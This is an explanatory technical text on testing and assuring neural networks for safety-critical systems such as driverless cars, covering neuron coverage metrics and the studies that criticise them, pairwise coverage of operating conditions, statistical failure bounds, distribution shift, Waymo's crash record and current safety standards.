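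Finer sections can expose failures that coarser ones miss. Suppose the training data had covered the whole ODD of the two-neuron network, so that the training ranges are 0 to 1 and 0 to 2. With k = 2, the tests (0.5, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.2) reach all four sections, and both pass. With k = 10, the top three sections of the second neuron require x₁ + x₂ to be at least 1.4. The network fails on every such input in its ODD, so any set of tests that reaches full coverage will expose a failure.

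Section coverage divides only the range of values each neuron produced on the training data, so it can't distinguish between tests that fall outside that range. Boundary coverage does count values outside it, but only once per neuron on each side. After a single unusual image pushes a neuron past one end of its range, other tests that push it past the same end add nothing to the score, even if they involve different conditions.

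Youcheng Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) adapted modified condition/decision coverage to neural networks in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*. They treat the neurons in one layer as the conditions and a neuron in the next layer as the decision. For sign-sign coverage, they consider every pair of condition and decision neurons. A pair is covered if both neurons change sign between two tests while every other neuron in the condition neuron's layer keeps its sign. A neuron's sign is the sign of its value before the ReLU.

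In the two-neuron network, the tests (0.5, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.9) cover the pair of the first neuron and the output. From the first test to the second, x₁ − x₂ changes from 0.4 to −0.7, x₁ + x₂ stays positive, and f changes from 0.3 to −0.6. Covering this pair always exposes a failure, but only because the requirement concerns the sign of the output. Sign changes inside a large network usually aren't tied to a requirement in this way.

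Surprise adequacy compares a test with the training data. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2019) defined it in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing Using Surprise Adequacy*, using an input's activation trace, which is the list of its neuron outputs. One version is

surprise = d₁ / d₂

where d₁ is the distance from the test's trace to the nearest training trace with the same label, and d₂ is the distance from that training trace to the nearest one with a different label. Another version estimates how densely the training traces fill the space around the test's trace and takes the negative logarithm of this density. To turn surprise into a coverage metric, the tester chooses a maximum value, divides the range below it into equal buckets, and counts the share of buckets that the tests reach.

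A surprising input does not always make the network fail. In the two-neuron network, the trace of (0.9, 0.1) is 0.57 from the training point's trace, and the network passes there, with f equal to 0.3. It fails at (0.5, 0.3), whose trace is only 0.28 away.

### Whether neuron coverage predicts anything useful

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Dong, Liu and colleagues compared coverage with robustness. They trained 25 image classifiers on MNIST or CIFAR-10, attacked each one with three methods, and retrained it separately on the adversarial examples from each attack. This gave them 100 networks, including the original 25. Their main measure of robustness was the CLEVER score, an estimate of how far one can change an image before the network's label for it may change.

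Kendall's rank correlation between neuron coverage and the CLEVER scores ranged from −0.16 to −0.29. This correlation is the share of pairs of networks that the two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so at −0.29 the network with the higher coverage has the lower score in about 65 of every 100 pairs. The only positive correlation between any coverage criterion and robustness was a weak one for strong neuron activation coverage on CIFAR-10.

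In this comparison, Dong and colleagues used the same test images for every network trained on a given dataset, so the differences in coverage came from the networks, not the tests. The result shows that a network's coverage on a standard test set is a poor guide to its robustness, but not whether a test set with higher coverage would find more errors in a given network.

Their other comparison is closer to how engineers would use coverage. They measured how much the adversarial examples raised coverage when added to the test set, and how much robustness changed after retraining. The two changes were unrelated, apart from a negative correlation between top-k neuron coverage and the CLEVER scores on CIFAR-10. They suggest that retraining differs from fixing a bug because it can produce what is effectively a new network.

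In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues varied the tests by adding a term to standard attack algorithms that favours inputs which activate more neurons. Tests with higher coverage exposed fewer errors, used images that looked less natural, and produced wrong answers concentrated in fewer classes.

### The case for Neural Coverage

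Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, argued that the fault lay in treating each neuron separately and reducing its output to "active" or "inactive". Their alternative, Neural Coverage (NLC), uses the covariance of each pair of neurons in a layer, which measures how far their outputs vary together across the tests:

NLC = sum over all layers of (1/m²) · Σᵢⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

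where m is the number of neurons in the layer, and the covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance.

One experiment compared the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with 100,000 noisy copies of just 100 of them. On a ResNet50, a common image classifier, the test images raised neuron coverage (at a threshold of 0.75) by 2.15 percentage points over the training data, while the noisy copies raised it by 4.54. NLC rose by 1.03 for the test images and 0.47 for the copies. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the older criteria mostly respond to the number of tests, while NLC responds to their diversity.

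They also used each criterion to guide test generation. A program altered images, for example by rotating, blurring or brightening them, and kept an altered image if it raised coverage. The table shows how many of the kept images the ResNet50 misclassified.

| Guidance | CIFAR-10: misclassified / kept | ImageNet: misclassified / kept |
|---|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 4,730 / 10,000 | 6,448 / 10,000 |
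| Neuron coverage | 1,063 / 1,817 | 3,309 / 4,157 |
| k-multisection neuron coverage | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 8 / 10 | 5 / 6 |
| Top-k neuron patterns | 5,983 / 9,380 | 7,190 / 10,000 |
| NLC | 8,716 / 10,000 | 9,975 / 10,000 |

NLC did best by a wide margin. Searches guided by several older criteria found far fewer errors than random changes did, because the program could hardly find any change that raised those criteria's scores. A guided search could try up to 50 changes before keeping one, while the random search kept its first, and the comparison does not account for this difference in computing time. Even so, selecting images by NLC clearly favoured those the network got wrong.

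Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that NLC is not a coverage metric. Two of them had helped to devise surprise adequacy, a competing criterion, but readers can check their main point with simple arithmetic. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, whereas adding tests can never lower code coverage.

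Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by ignoring any test that would lower the value. The result then depends on the order of the tests. In the example, it is 100 if the larger outputs come first and 62.5 if they come last. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the ImageNet test images 20 times, the lowest NLC value for one network was 10.42 per cent below the highest. They also found that a network's last layer contributed more than 89 per cent of the total. Because NLC has no maximum, testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

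Yuan and colleagues expected a set of adversarial examples to score higher than the ordinary test set because it reveals more errors. Kim and colleagues also object to this expectation. They argue that a set of only unusual cases may find many faults and still leave most normal operation untested, so its coverage should be low. They also doubt that the noisy copies are less diverse in every relevant sense, since diversity depends on how it is measured. But they accept the design of the experiment on generating tests, and their criticism does not refute the case for using NLC to guide a search.

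### Errors and noise in language models

Adding failing inputs to a test set usually raises its coverage, which might suggest that coverage detects errors. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether the errors cause this rise. They used transformer language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama-2, and started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly. In one example, changing "How" to "Htow" left the model's answer the same, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" made it wrong. They compared the rise in coverage from adding 5,000 harmless alterations with the rise from adding 5,000 that caused errors.

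On models with Llama-2's type of architecture, neuron boundary coverage rose by 21.6 percentage points with harmless changes and by 22.1 with harmful ones. Across all criteria and models, Ren and colleagues attributed only 0.32 per cent extra coverage to errors. Most of the increase came from adding new inputs of any kind.

Coverage did better as a measure of diversity. Ren and colleagues compared varied texts with altered copies of a small selection, and expected the varied set to have the highest coverage, even against a larger set of copies. On classification tasks, it did in 26 of 33 combinations of criterion, setting and model. Coverage was also higher for texts from two classes than for texts from one in 30 of 33 combinations.

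These results conflict with Yuan and colleagues' finding that older criteria mainly respond to quantity, possibly because they counted only the increase over the training data. Using coverage to guide test generation produced slightly more adversarial texts, by 4.56 per cent according to the paper's abstract and 3.35 per cent according to its introduction. That is far less than the gain from NLC on images.

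A tester can therefore use some of these criteria to notice when a set of tests is repetitive, or to guide a search. None of the studies supports a rule such as "release the system at 95 per cent neuron coverage".

### Coverage of operating conditions

Neuron coverage doesn't directly measure whether a network has been tested in conditions such as rain or darkness. Yuan and colleagues note that the CIFAR-10 training images alone activate every neuron of a ResNet50 at a threshold of 0.2, so adding tests under new conditions could not raise coverage further. For an operational design domain (ODD), engineers can instead count the conditions tested.

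Suppose the engineers of the motorway system choose ten attributes, such as rainfall, light and distance to the vehicle ahead, and divide each into four values. This gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Simulating them one after another, for a minute each, would take about two years.

Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka proposed a smaller target in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018). Their k-projection coverage looks at only k attributes at a time. For every choice of k attributes, the tests must include every combination of those attributes' values. With n attributes of v values each, the number of combinations to cover is

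C(n, k) · vᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attributes from n. For k = 2, ten attributes form 45 pairs with 16 combinations each, or 720 pairs of values. A single test covers 45 of them at once.

Full coverage of pairs needs at least 16 tests, because any two attributes with four values each have 16 combinations. For ten attributes, 16 tests are not enough. Each pair of values would have to occur exactly once, so no two tests could agree on more than one attribute. But each test would share its value with three others on every attribute, which makes 30 agreements with only 15 other tests. Sixteen tests can cover up to five attributes, and 28 are enough for ten. The 28 can be built by using the 16 tests for the first five attributes, copying their values to the other five, and adding 12 tests. If each attribute's values are numbered 1 to 4, each added test gives the first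 five attributes one number and the last five a different one, and the 12 tests cover every such combination.

Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka also let engineers assign weights, so that important combinations need several data points instead of one, and use rules to exclude impossible combinations. The weights express importance, which may differ from how often a condition occurs in use. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka's prototype generates test cases for a vision system in automated driving.

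### What covering every pair leaves untested

Pairwise testing comes from ordinary software, where many failures depend on only one or two settings. But a camera system may fail only when three conditions coincide, such as a wet road, darkness and a lorry close ahead. Pairwise tests could include each pair of these conditions without ever combining all three. Ten attributes with four values each have 7,680 combinations of three values. Each test covers 120 of these, so 28 tests cover at most 3,360, or 44 per cent.

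Choosing k = 3 would close this gap, but it would require at least 64 tests and leave most combinations of four values untested. Each increase of one in k multiplies the minimum number of tests by four, so k = 10 again requires 1,048,576 tests.

The figure also depends on which attributes the engineers thought of. Suppose they cover all 720 pairs in tests that all use a clean lens, then add the state of the lens as an eleventh attribute with four values. The old tests cover 760 of the resulting 880 pairs, so coverage falls from 100 to 86 per cent even though neither the system nor the tests have changed.

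In *Input Distribution Coverage*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) train a generative model to represent each input by a few learned features, so they don't have to write the list by hand. They then count the combinations of those features that appear in the tests. Kim and colleagues report that this metric correlates strongly with fault detection. But the model learns its features from data, so it is unlikely to learn a separate feature for a kind of variation that never occurs in the data.

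### From a covered cell to untested inputs

Each combination of values, such as "light rain, dusk, lorry ahead", defines a cell of the operational design domain (ODD). A coverage metric counts a cell as covered once the tests include enough images from it, often just one. The metric measures how many cells the tests have covered. Extending the test results to other images in a cell requires assuming that the network behaves similarly on all of them.

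In ordinary software there is some reason to assume that inputs in the same cell behave alike, because inputs that take the same branch run the same instructions. The assumption is much weaker for a camera system. In the driving experiments of Ghalan and colleagues, one network's average steering deviation was within the tolerance when the low-sun effect was at full strength but outside it at an intermediate strength, although both would belong to a cell labelled "low sun".

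The two-neuron network violates the assumption even when the cells depend on the neurons. Both neurons are active wherever x₁ exceeds x₂, so all these inputs belong to one cell, a triangle that fills half the ODD. The test (0.5, 0.1) covers the cell and passes, but the network fails on about 56 per cent of it.

Verification would replace the assumption with a calculation. Within this triangle, f equals 0.5 − 2x₂, which is linear, so its lowest value occurs at a corner. At the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), f is 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. If all three values had been positive, they would have proved the requirement for the whole triangle, including untested inputs. Without the linearity argument, they would have shown only that the requirement held at the three corners.

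An uncovered cell is informative even without that assumption, because engineers can see which conditions they have not tested. If no test combines a wet road, darkness and spray from a lorry, they know to add one that does.

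## Statistical testing and records of operation

A coverage metric shows which conditions the tests have exercised, but it gives no probability of failure. Statistical testing estimates that probability. The tester draws inputs at random from the operational profile, which is the mix of inputs expected in use, and counts the failures.

### A bound from tests without failures

Suppose a network fails on a share p of the inputs in the profile. The chance that it passes n independent random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n passes, the tester can rule out every p for which that chance would have been below 5 per cent. The largest p that remains satisfies

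(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

After n independent tests without a failure, the failure probability p is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. This limit is the value of p at which the chance of passing all n tests, (1 − p)^n, equals 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. A limit of one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure, or 4.6 million at 99 per cent confidence. If one test fails, the 95 per cent limit rises to about 4.7/n.

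This formula doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of pixels, so statistical testing avoids the scaling limits of verifiers. It also finds the fault in the two-neuron network almost immediately. That network violates its requirement on 72 per cent of its ODD, so three points drawn uniformly at random from the ODD have only about a 2 per cent chance of all passing.

If the tester draws points only from the certified square around the training point, every test passes and the limit falls towards zero as n grows. That limit is correct for the square but does not apply to the other 96 per cent of the ODD.

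The tests also have to be independent. A camera that takes 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames in an hour, but successive frames are nearly identical, so they amount to far fewer independent tests. Counting each frame as a test would wrongly give a limit of 1 in 36,000 after one sunny hour on one road. Vehicle testers therefore usually count hours, miles or journeys.

### How much testing very low failure rates need

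Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. At that limit, the mean time to failure is 10 billion hours, so observing a single failure would take, on average, 1,141,550 years with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units running side by side.

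Butler and Finelli examined whether developers could shorten the testing by fixing each fault they find and extrapolating the improvement. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. Extending the trend, they calculated that developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

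Another way to reduce failures is to combine two systems. If each fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, both will rarely fail in the same hour. Butler and Finelli object that no feasible experiment can confirm independence at such low rates. Two camera networks trained on the same dry daylight images might well fail together on a wet road at night. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that one can scientifically justify only relatively modest levels of reliability.

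A short calculation suggests that a period without failures gives only modest assurance about future reliability. If an engineer initially considers every failure rate equally likely and then watches a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it runs for another 1,000 hours without one is exactly one half.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same statistics to cars. For every 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes. The table gives the miles a driverless fleet would need to drive to meet each of three aims at 95 per cent confidence.

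| Aim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing even the shortest test for deaths, because it would average three deaths in 275 million miles. It would need to be about 4.3 times as safe to have an even chance.

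Ghalan and colleagues cite a calculation that a vehicle would need to drive 6.62 billion test kilometres on a German motorway to show that it is safer than human drivers. This is ten times the average distance that human drivers cover there between fatal accidents, which is 662 million kilometres. A vehicle about twice as safe as human drivers would have an even chance of passing the test. For German roads as a whole, the same calculation gives 2.1 billion kilometres, because fatal accidents are more frequent there and an improvement takes less driving to show.

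These distances apply to a single version of the system. If the manufacturer retrains the network, it needs to justify counting the miles driven by the earlier version.

### Certified accuracy as an estimate from a sample

Certified accuracy also has sampling error. The smaller CNN-7 network in the earlier table had a certified accuracy of 66.04 per cent at ε = 2/255, measured on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Another 10,000 images from the same source would give a slightly different figure.

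Hoeffding's inequality limits the difference. Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, give a version for error rates. With m random test inputs, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than

√(ln(1/δ) / (2m))

with probability at most δ. For 95 per cent confidence in both directions, δ is 0.025 on each side, and with m = 10,000 the margin is about 1.4 percentage points. The share of images that the verifier would certify in the whole population is then between 64.7 and 67.4 per cent.

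The inequality requires that nobody used the test images to choose the network. That is doubtful for CIFAR-10, since researchers have compared methods on the same test set for years. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) cites experiments in which CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers did much worse on new test sets collected by the original procedure. The real uncertainty may therefore be well above 1.4 points, even for photographs of the same kind.

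### Whether a test set is a random sample

Goldman and Tsotsos, in a paper subtitled "Why You Will Never Have Enough Images", doubt that most image test sets support any such margin. Dataset creators usually choose some classes and a number of images for each, then fill these quotas from search engines or their own photographs rather than sampling at random from the images the network will process in use.

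For a very large number N of possible images, of which n are in the test set, they give the expected squared error of the measured accuracy as approximately

ρ² · ((N − n)/n) · σ²

where σ² is the variance of the network's results and is at most 1/4. The crucial term is ρ, the correlation between whether an image is in the test set and whether the network classifies it correctly. Random selection keeps ρ² near 1/N, so the error shrinks as n grows. With any other method of selection, one can't calculate ρ from the test set. In the worst case, the test set contains only images that the network gets right, and its measured accuracy is 100 per cent whatever the true accuracy is.

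In their example, ρ is 0.1 and the test set contains half of all possible images, yet the resulting accuracy estimate is no better than one from a random sample of 100 images. They infer that estimating accuracy to within 5 percentage points requires testing at least half the population, or 5 × 10¹⁹ images if the population is 10²⁰.

That inference goes too far, because the assumed ρ of 0.1 is impossible for any realistic test set. By a limit in the same paper, ρ can't exceed about 3 in a million when the test set has a billion of those 10²⁰ images. Goldman and Tsotsos's argument does show that a large number of images guarantees nothing by itself. Any guarantee has to come from knowing how the images were selected. For example, they cite a survey of 250,000 people that was no more accurate than a random sample of 10.

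Random sampling is possible in some settings. If a hospital tests a network on every X-ray it took in a year, and the next year's X-rays are similar, the results apply to that hospital. A vehicle manufacturer could similarly save randomly chosen frames from its cars' journeys. The sample would represent the roads, seasons and cameras of those journeys, and would include things that nobody thought to list in the ODD, such as mud on the lens, as often as they occur.

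Goldman and Tsotsos recommend examining how a network reaches its decisions instead of measuring its accuracy. Such an examination might reveal that a network recognises ships by the water around them, but it doesn't produce a failure rate.

### When fog becomes more common

A random sample represents only the mix of driving conditions from which it was drawn. Suppose a network fails on one image in a million in a region where fog makes up 0.1 per cent of driving. If all of those failures occur in fog, which is possible, the network fails on 1 in 1,000 foggy images. On a coast where fog makes up 20 per cent of driving, its overall failure rate can then reach 0.2 × 1/1,000, or 2 in 10,000. That is 200 times the original rate, although the network's failure rate in fog has not changed.

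More generally, if no kind of input becomes more than r times as common, the failure rate can't rise by more than a factor of r. Here r is 200. If a new kind of input was absent from the old mix, r is infinite, and the old tests set no limit on the failure rate.

Testing fog separately avoids this problem. Three million random foggy images without a failure would bound the failure rate in fog at one in a million, however common fog is in the new region. Collecting that many foggy images from ordinary driving in the old region would take 3 billion images.

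A bound that also allows for new conditions uses the total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two mixes assign to any one set of inputs. The inputs on which the network fails form such a set, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + total variation distance

In the fog example, the distance is 0.2 − 0.001 = 0.199, and the bound is 19.9 per cent. That is about 1,000 times higher than 2 in 10,000, because every additional foggy image could cause a failure. If 3 per cent of the new driving is on snow and the old mix had none, the failure rate can rise by up to 3 percentage points. The bound is useful only when new conditions are rare or the system can tolerate frequent failures.

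Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, used another measure, the Hellinger distance H. When each test either passes or fails and the old failure rate is p, their bound on the new rate comes to

sin²(arcsin √p + arccos(1 − H²))

as long as the sum in brackets is at most a right angle. The method needs only the network's results on a sample, so it works for networks of any size. In the fog example, 1 − H² is 0.908 and the bound is 17.6 per cent, only slightly better than before. The bound also assumes that someone knows a limit on H. An engineer who knows how often fog occurs in both regions can calculate it, provided that the images within each condition stay the same. For an unknown change in the images, the engineer can only ask what would follow if H were, say, 0.1.

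Sinha, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, measured how far inputs have to move to turn one mix into another. This is the Wasserstein distance. For every mix whose distance from the training data is at most ρ (here a distance, not a correlation), the average loss is at most

γρ + average over training inputs x of the maximum over x′ of [loss(x′) − γ·c(x, x′)]

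where c is the cost of moving x to x′, usually a squared distance, and γ is any positive number. Every input may move, but a long move costs more, so a few images can change a lot if the others hardly change. The maximum is easy to compute reliably only if the loss is smooth and γ is large. This restricts the guarantee to fairly small shifts and excludes ordinary ReLU networks, whose slope changes abruptly.

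Fog is a large shift by this measure. Brightening every value of a 32 × 32 colour image by 30 of its 255 steps moves it an ℓ2 distance of 6.5, whereas the certified radii reported earlier for CIFAR-10 were mostly below 0.5. A certificate over sets of distributions can guarantee an average instead of a result for one image, but if it measures distance in pixel values, it still doesn't cover shifts as large as fog.

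### Combining proofs with test results

Proofs and statistics can also support one calculation. If an engineer divides the input space into cells, then

failure probability = sum over all cells of (probability of the cell in use) × (share of the cell on which the network fails)

The operational profile gives the first factor, the probability that an input falls in a given cell. The second factor, the probability that the network fails on an input in that cell, is zero if a certificate shows that the output is correct throughout the cell. Local tests can estimate the second factor for the other cells.

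The ODD of the two-neuron network can be divided into 25 squares with sides of 0.2, one of which is the certified square. The network fails on about 75 per cent of the area outside that square. If 90 per cent of operation falls within the certified square and the rest is spread evenly over the other 24, the failure probability is about 7.5 per cent. If the share within the certified square is 99.9 per cent, the failure probability is about 0.075 per cent. The network and the proof are the same in both cases, so an error in the operational profile changes the calculated failure probability as much as an error in the network would.

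Camera images would need far too many cells for this, so one would have to describe each image by a few learned features and estimate the probabilities from data. A condition missing from the data would then get a weight close to zero, even if the network handles it very badly.

Walker and Lomuscio's method uses a region where a verifier has proved that the network makes no errors. In their example, 100 random tests show an error rate of 5 per cent, and the margin is 12.2 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, which puts the upper limit on the true error rate at 17.2 per cent. If the verified region contains about 21 per cent of the inputs met in operation, the chance that the true error rate exceeds this limit halves from 5 to 2.5 per cent. If the confidence is kept at 95 per cent instead, the margin falls only to about 10.9 points.

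If n tests are drawn from the whole mix and none fails, such a proof doesn't improve the 3/n limit, because the tests in the verified region were certain to pass. The proof helps when the tester draws tests only from outside that region. If it covers 90 per cent of operation, all n tests can come from the remaining 10 per cent. Again, if none fails, the failure probability there is below 3/n and the overall probability is below 0.3/n, so the tester needs only a tenth as many tests to reach the same limit.

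Walker and Lomuscio assume that the share of operating inputs that fall inside the verified region is known, and suggest estimating it by counting how many new samples fall inside. This would be practical for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. With pixel-wise certificates, however, a new road photograph will almost never lie within 8/255 of a stored one. The count would probably be zero, in which case the proofs would not improve the bound.

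### The record of a driverless fleet

The largest mileage comparison for a driverless fleet comes from its operator, Waymo, which compares the crashes of its driverless taxis in the United States with those of human drivers over the same distance. By the end of June 2026, the comparison covered 271.3 million driverless miles: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

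The published results are reductions, from which one can calculate approximate numbers of crashes.

| Crashes | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Waymo (approx.) | Human benchmark (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 | 3 | 58 |
| Any airbag deployed | 82% | 357 | 80 | 435 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | 185 | 1,025 |

Chance can't explain these differences. With three crashes observed, the expected number could be as high as about 9, still less than a sixth of 58. The result has also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an early study of 7.1 million miles, in which the rate of injury crashes was already 80 per cent below the human benchmark.

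The choice of benchmark is a bigger source of doubt. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* explains that Waymo corrects the injury benchmark by 32 per cent because human drivers don't report every minor crash. Without the correction, the reduction would still exceed 70 per cent. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports another objection, that a comparison with the average car, which may be old, mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Insurance data weaken this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles that found 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than for those in new cars with driver assistance.

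An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. IIHS counted only crashes that it judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which was 22 per cent of the 736 reports it reviewed, so the result depends partly on that judgement.

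The same study found that Waymo's record varied widely between cities. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, its crash rate was 76 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent below in Los Angeles and 35 per cent below in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent above, though on a small sample. A forecast for San Francisco based only on the Phoenix figures would have overstated the reduction in crashes.

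Waymo's record applies to a particular operational design domain (ODD). Waymo compares its cars with human crash rates on surface streets, not motorways, and Quartz (2026) reports that the fleet drives only on urban roads it has already mapped. None of the five areas in the record has regular snow. The 271.3 million miles are therefore good evidence that the cars injure fewer people on these streets than human drivers do, but almost no evidence of how safe they would be on a snowy motorway.

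Even on the same streets, there are too few miles to estimate how well the cars handle rare hazards. A hazard that a car meets once in 100 million miles would have come up about three times. The total is slightly below the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a fleet with no deaths, and Clubic reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Infobae quotes Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who argues that such totals can work as publicity and play down unusual cases. Separate figures for fog, heavy rain and darkness, with the miles driven in each, would partly address his concern.

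Investigations of individual failures provide a different kind of evidence. In October 2024 the American road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a person has to supervise. It did so after four crashes in reduced visibility from conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. NHTSA set out to examine whether the system can detect reduced visibility and respond properly.

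An engineer who claims that a similar camera system works throughout its operational design domain can use the four crashes to identify specific conditions to test. The crashes don't give a failure rate without the number of miles driven in such conditions, and opening an investigation is not a finding of fault. If an investigation establishes that the system failed to detect its own loss of visibility, millions of clear-weather miles driven by another fleet are not evidence that its cars lack the same fault.

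### What current guidance asks for

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at the strictest of its four safety levels, but recognises that demonstrating very high reliability this way is very difficult. Goldman and Tsotsos list the maximum failure rates for that level as 10⁻⁸ per hour for a function that runs continuously and 10⁻⁴ per use for one that runs rarely. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating the first rate would take 300 million hours without a failure, and the second would take 30,000 uses. Statistical testing could therefore be practical for a fallback manoeuvre that a car seldom needs, but not for a network that steers all the time.

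Three newer documents deal with automated vehicles or their AI components. In September 2026 Ghalan and colleagues cited them in their editions of 2022, 2024 and 2023:

- ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned, such as a working camera system that misses a pedestrian in fog. It separates known from unknown hazardous scenarios. Developers test the system in the known ones, search for unknown ones by methods such as long road trials and randomised simulation, and keep monitoring after release.
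- ISO/PAS 8800 applies to AI components in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, a type of document that ISO can issue before there is full agreement on a standard. It asks for a reasoned argument that the component is safe, with evidence about its training data, its tests and its behaviour in operation.
- UL 4600 applies to a complete autonomous product. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument with supporting evidence, and expects the company to use field data to check the assumptions in that argument.

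The European aviation regulator, EASA, published its second guidance paper on machine learning in 2024. In it, EASA asks applicants to define the ODD, show that the data represent it, estimate how well the model will perform on new data, and verify that the model's outputs are stable and robust. EASA treats formal proofs as one way to provide part of this evidence, a use explored in the ForMuLA study. The guidance is not legally binding, and EASA began consulting on more formal specifications in late 2025.

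None of these documents sets a minimum certified radius, coverage level or test mileage for a neural network. The developer has to argue that the evidence is sufficient, and an assessor judges the argument. Ghalan and colleagues point out that the standards are difficult to apply to networks that turn camera images directly into steering commands. The standards assume that developers can list the ways a system might fail, and such a list is hardest to write for the networks that drive best.
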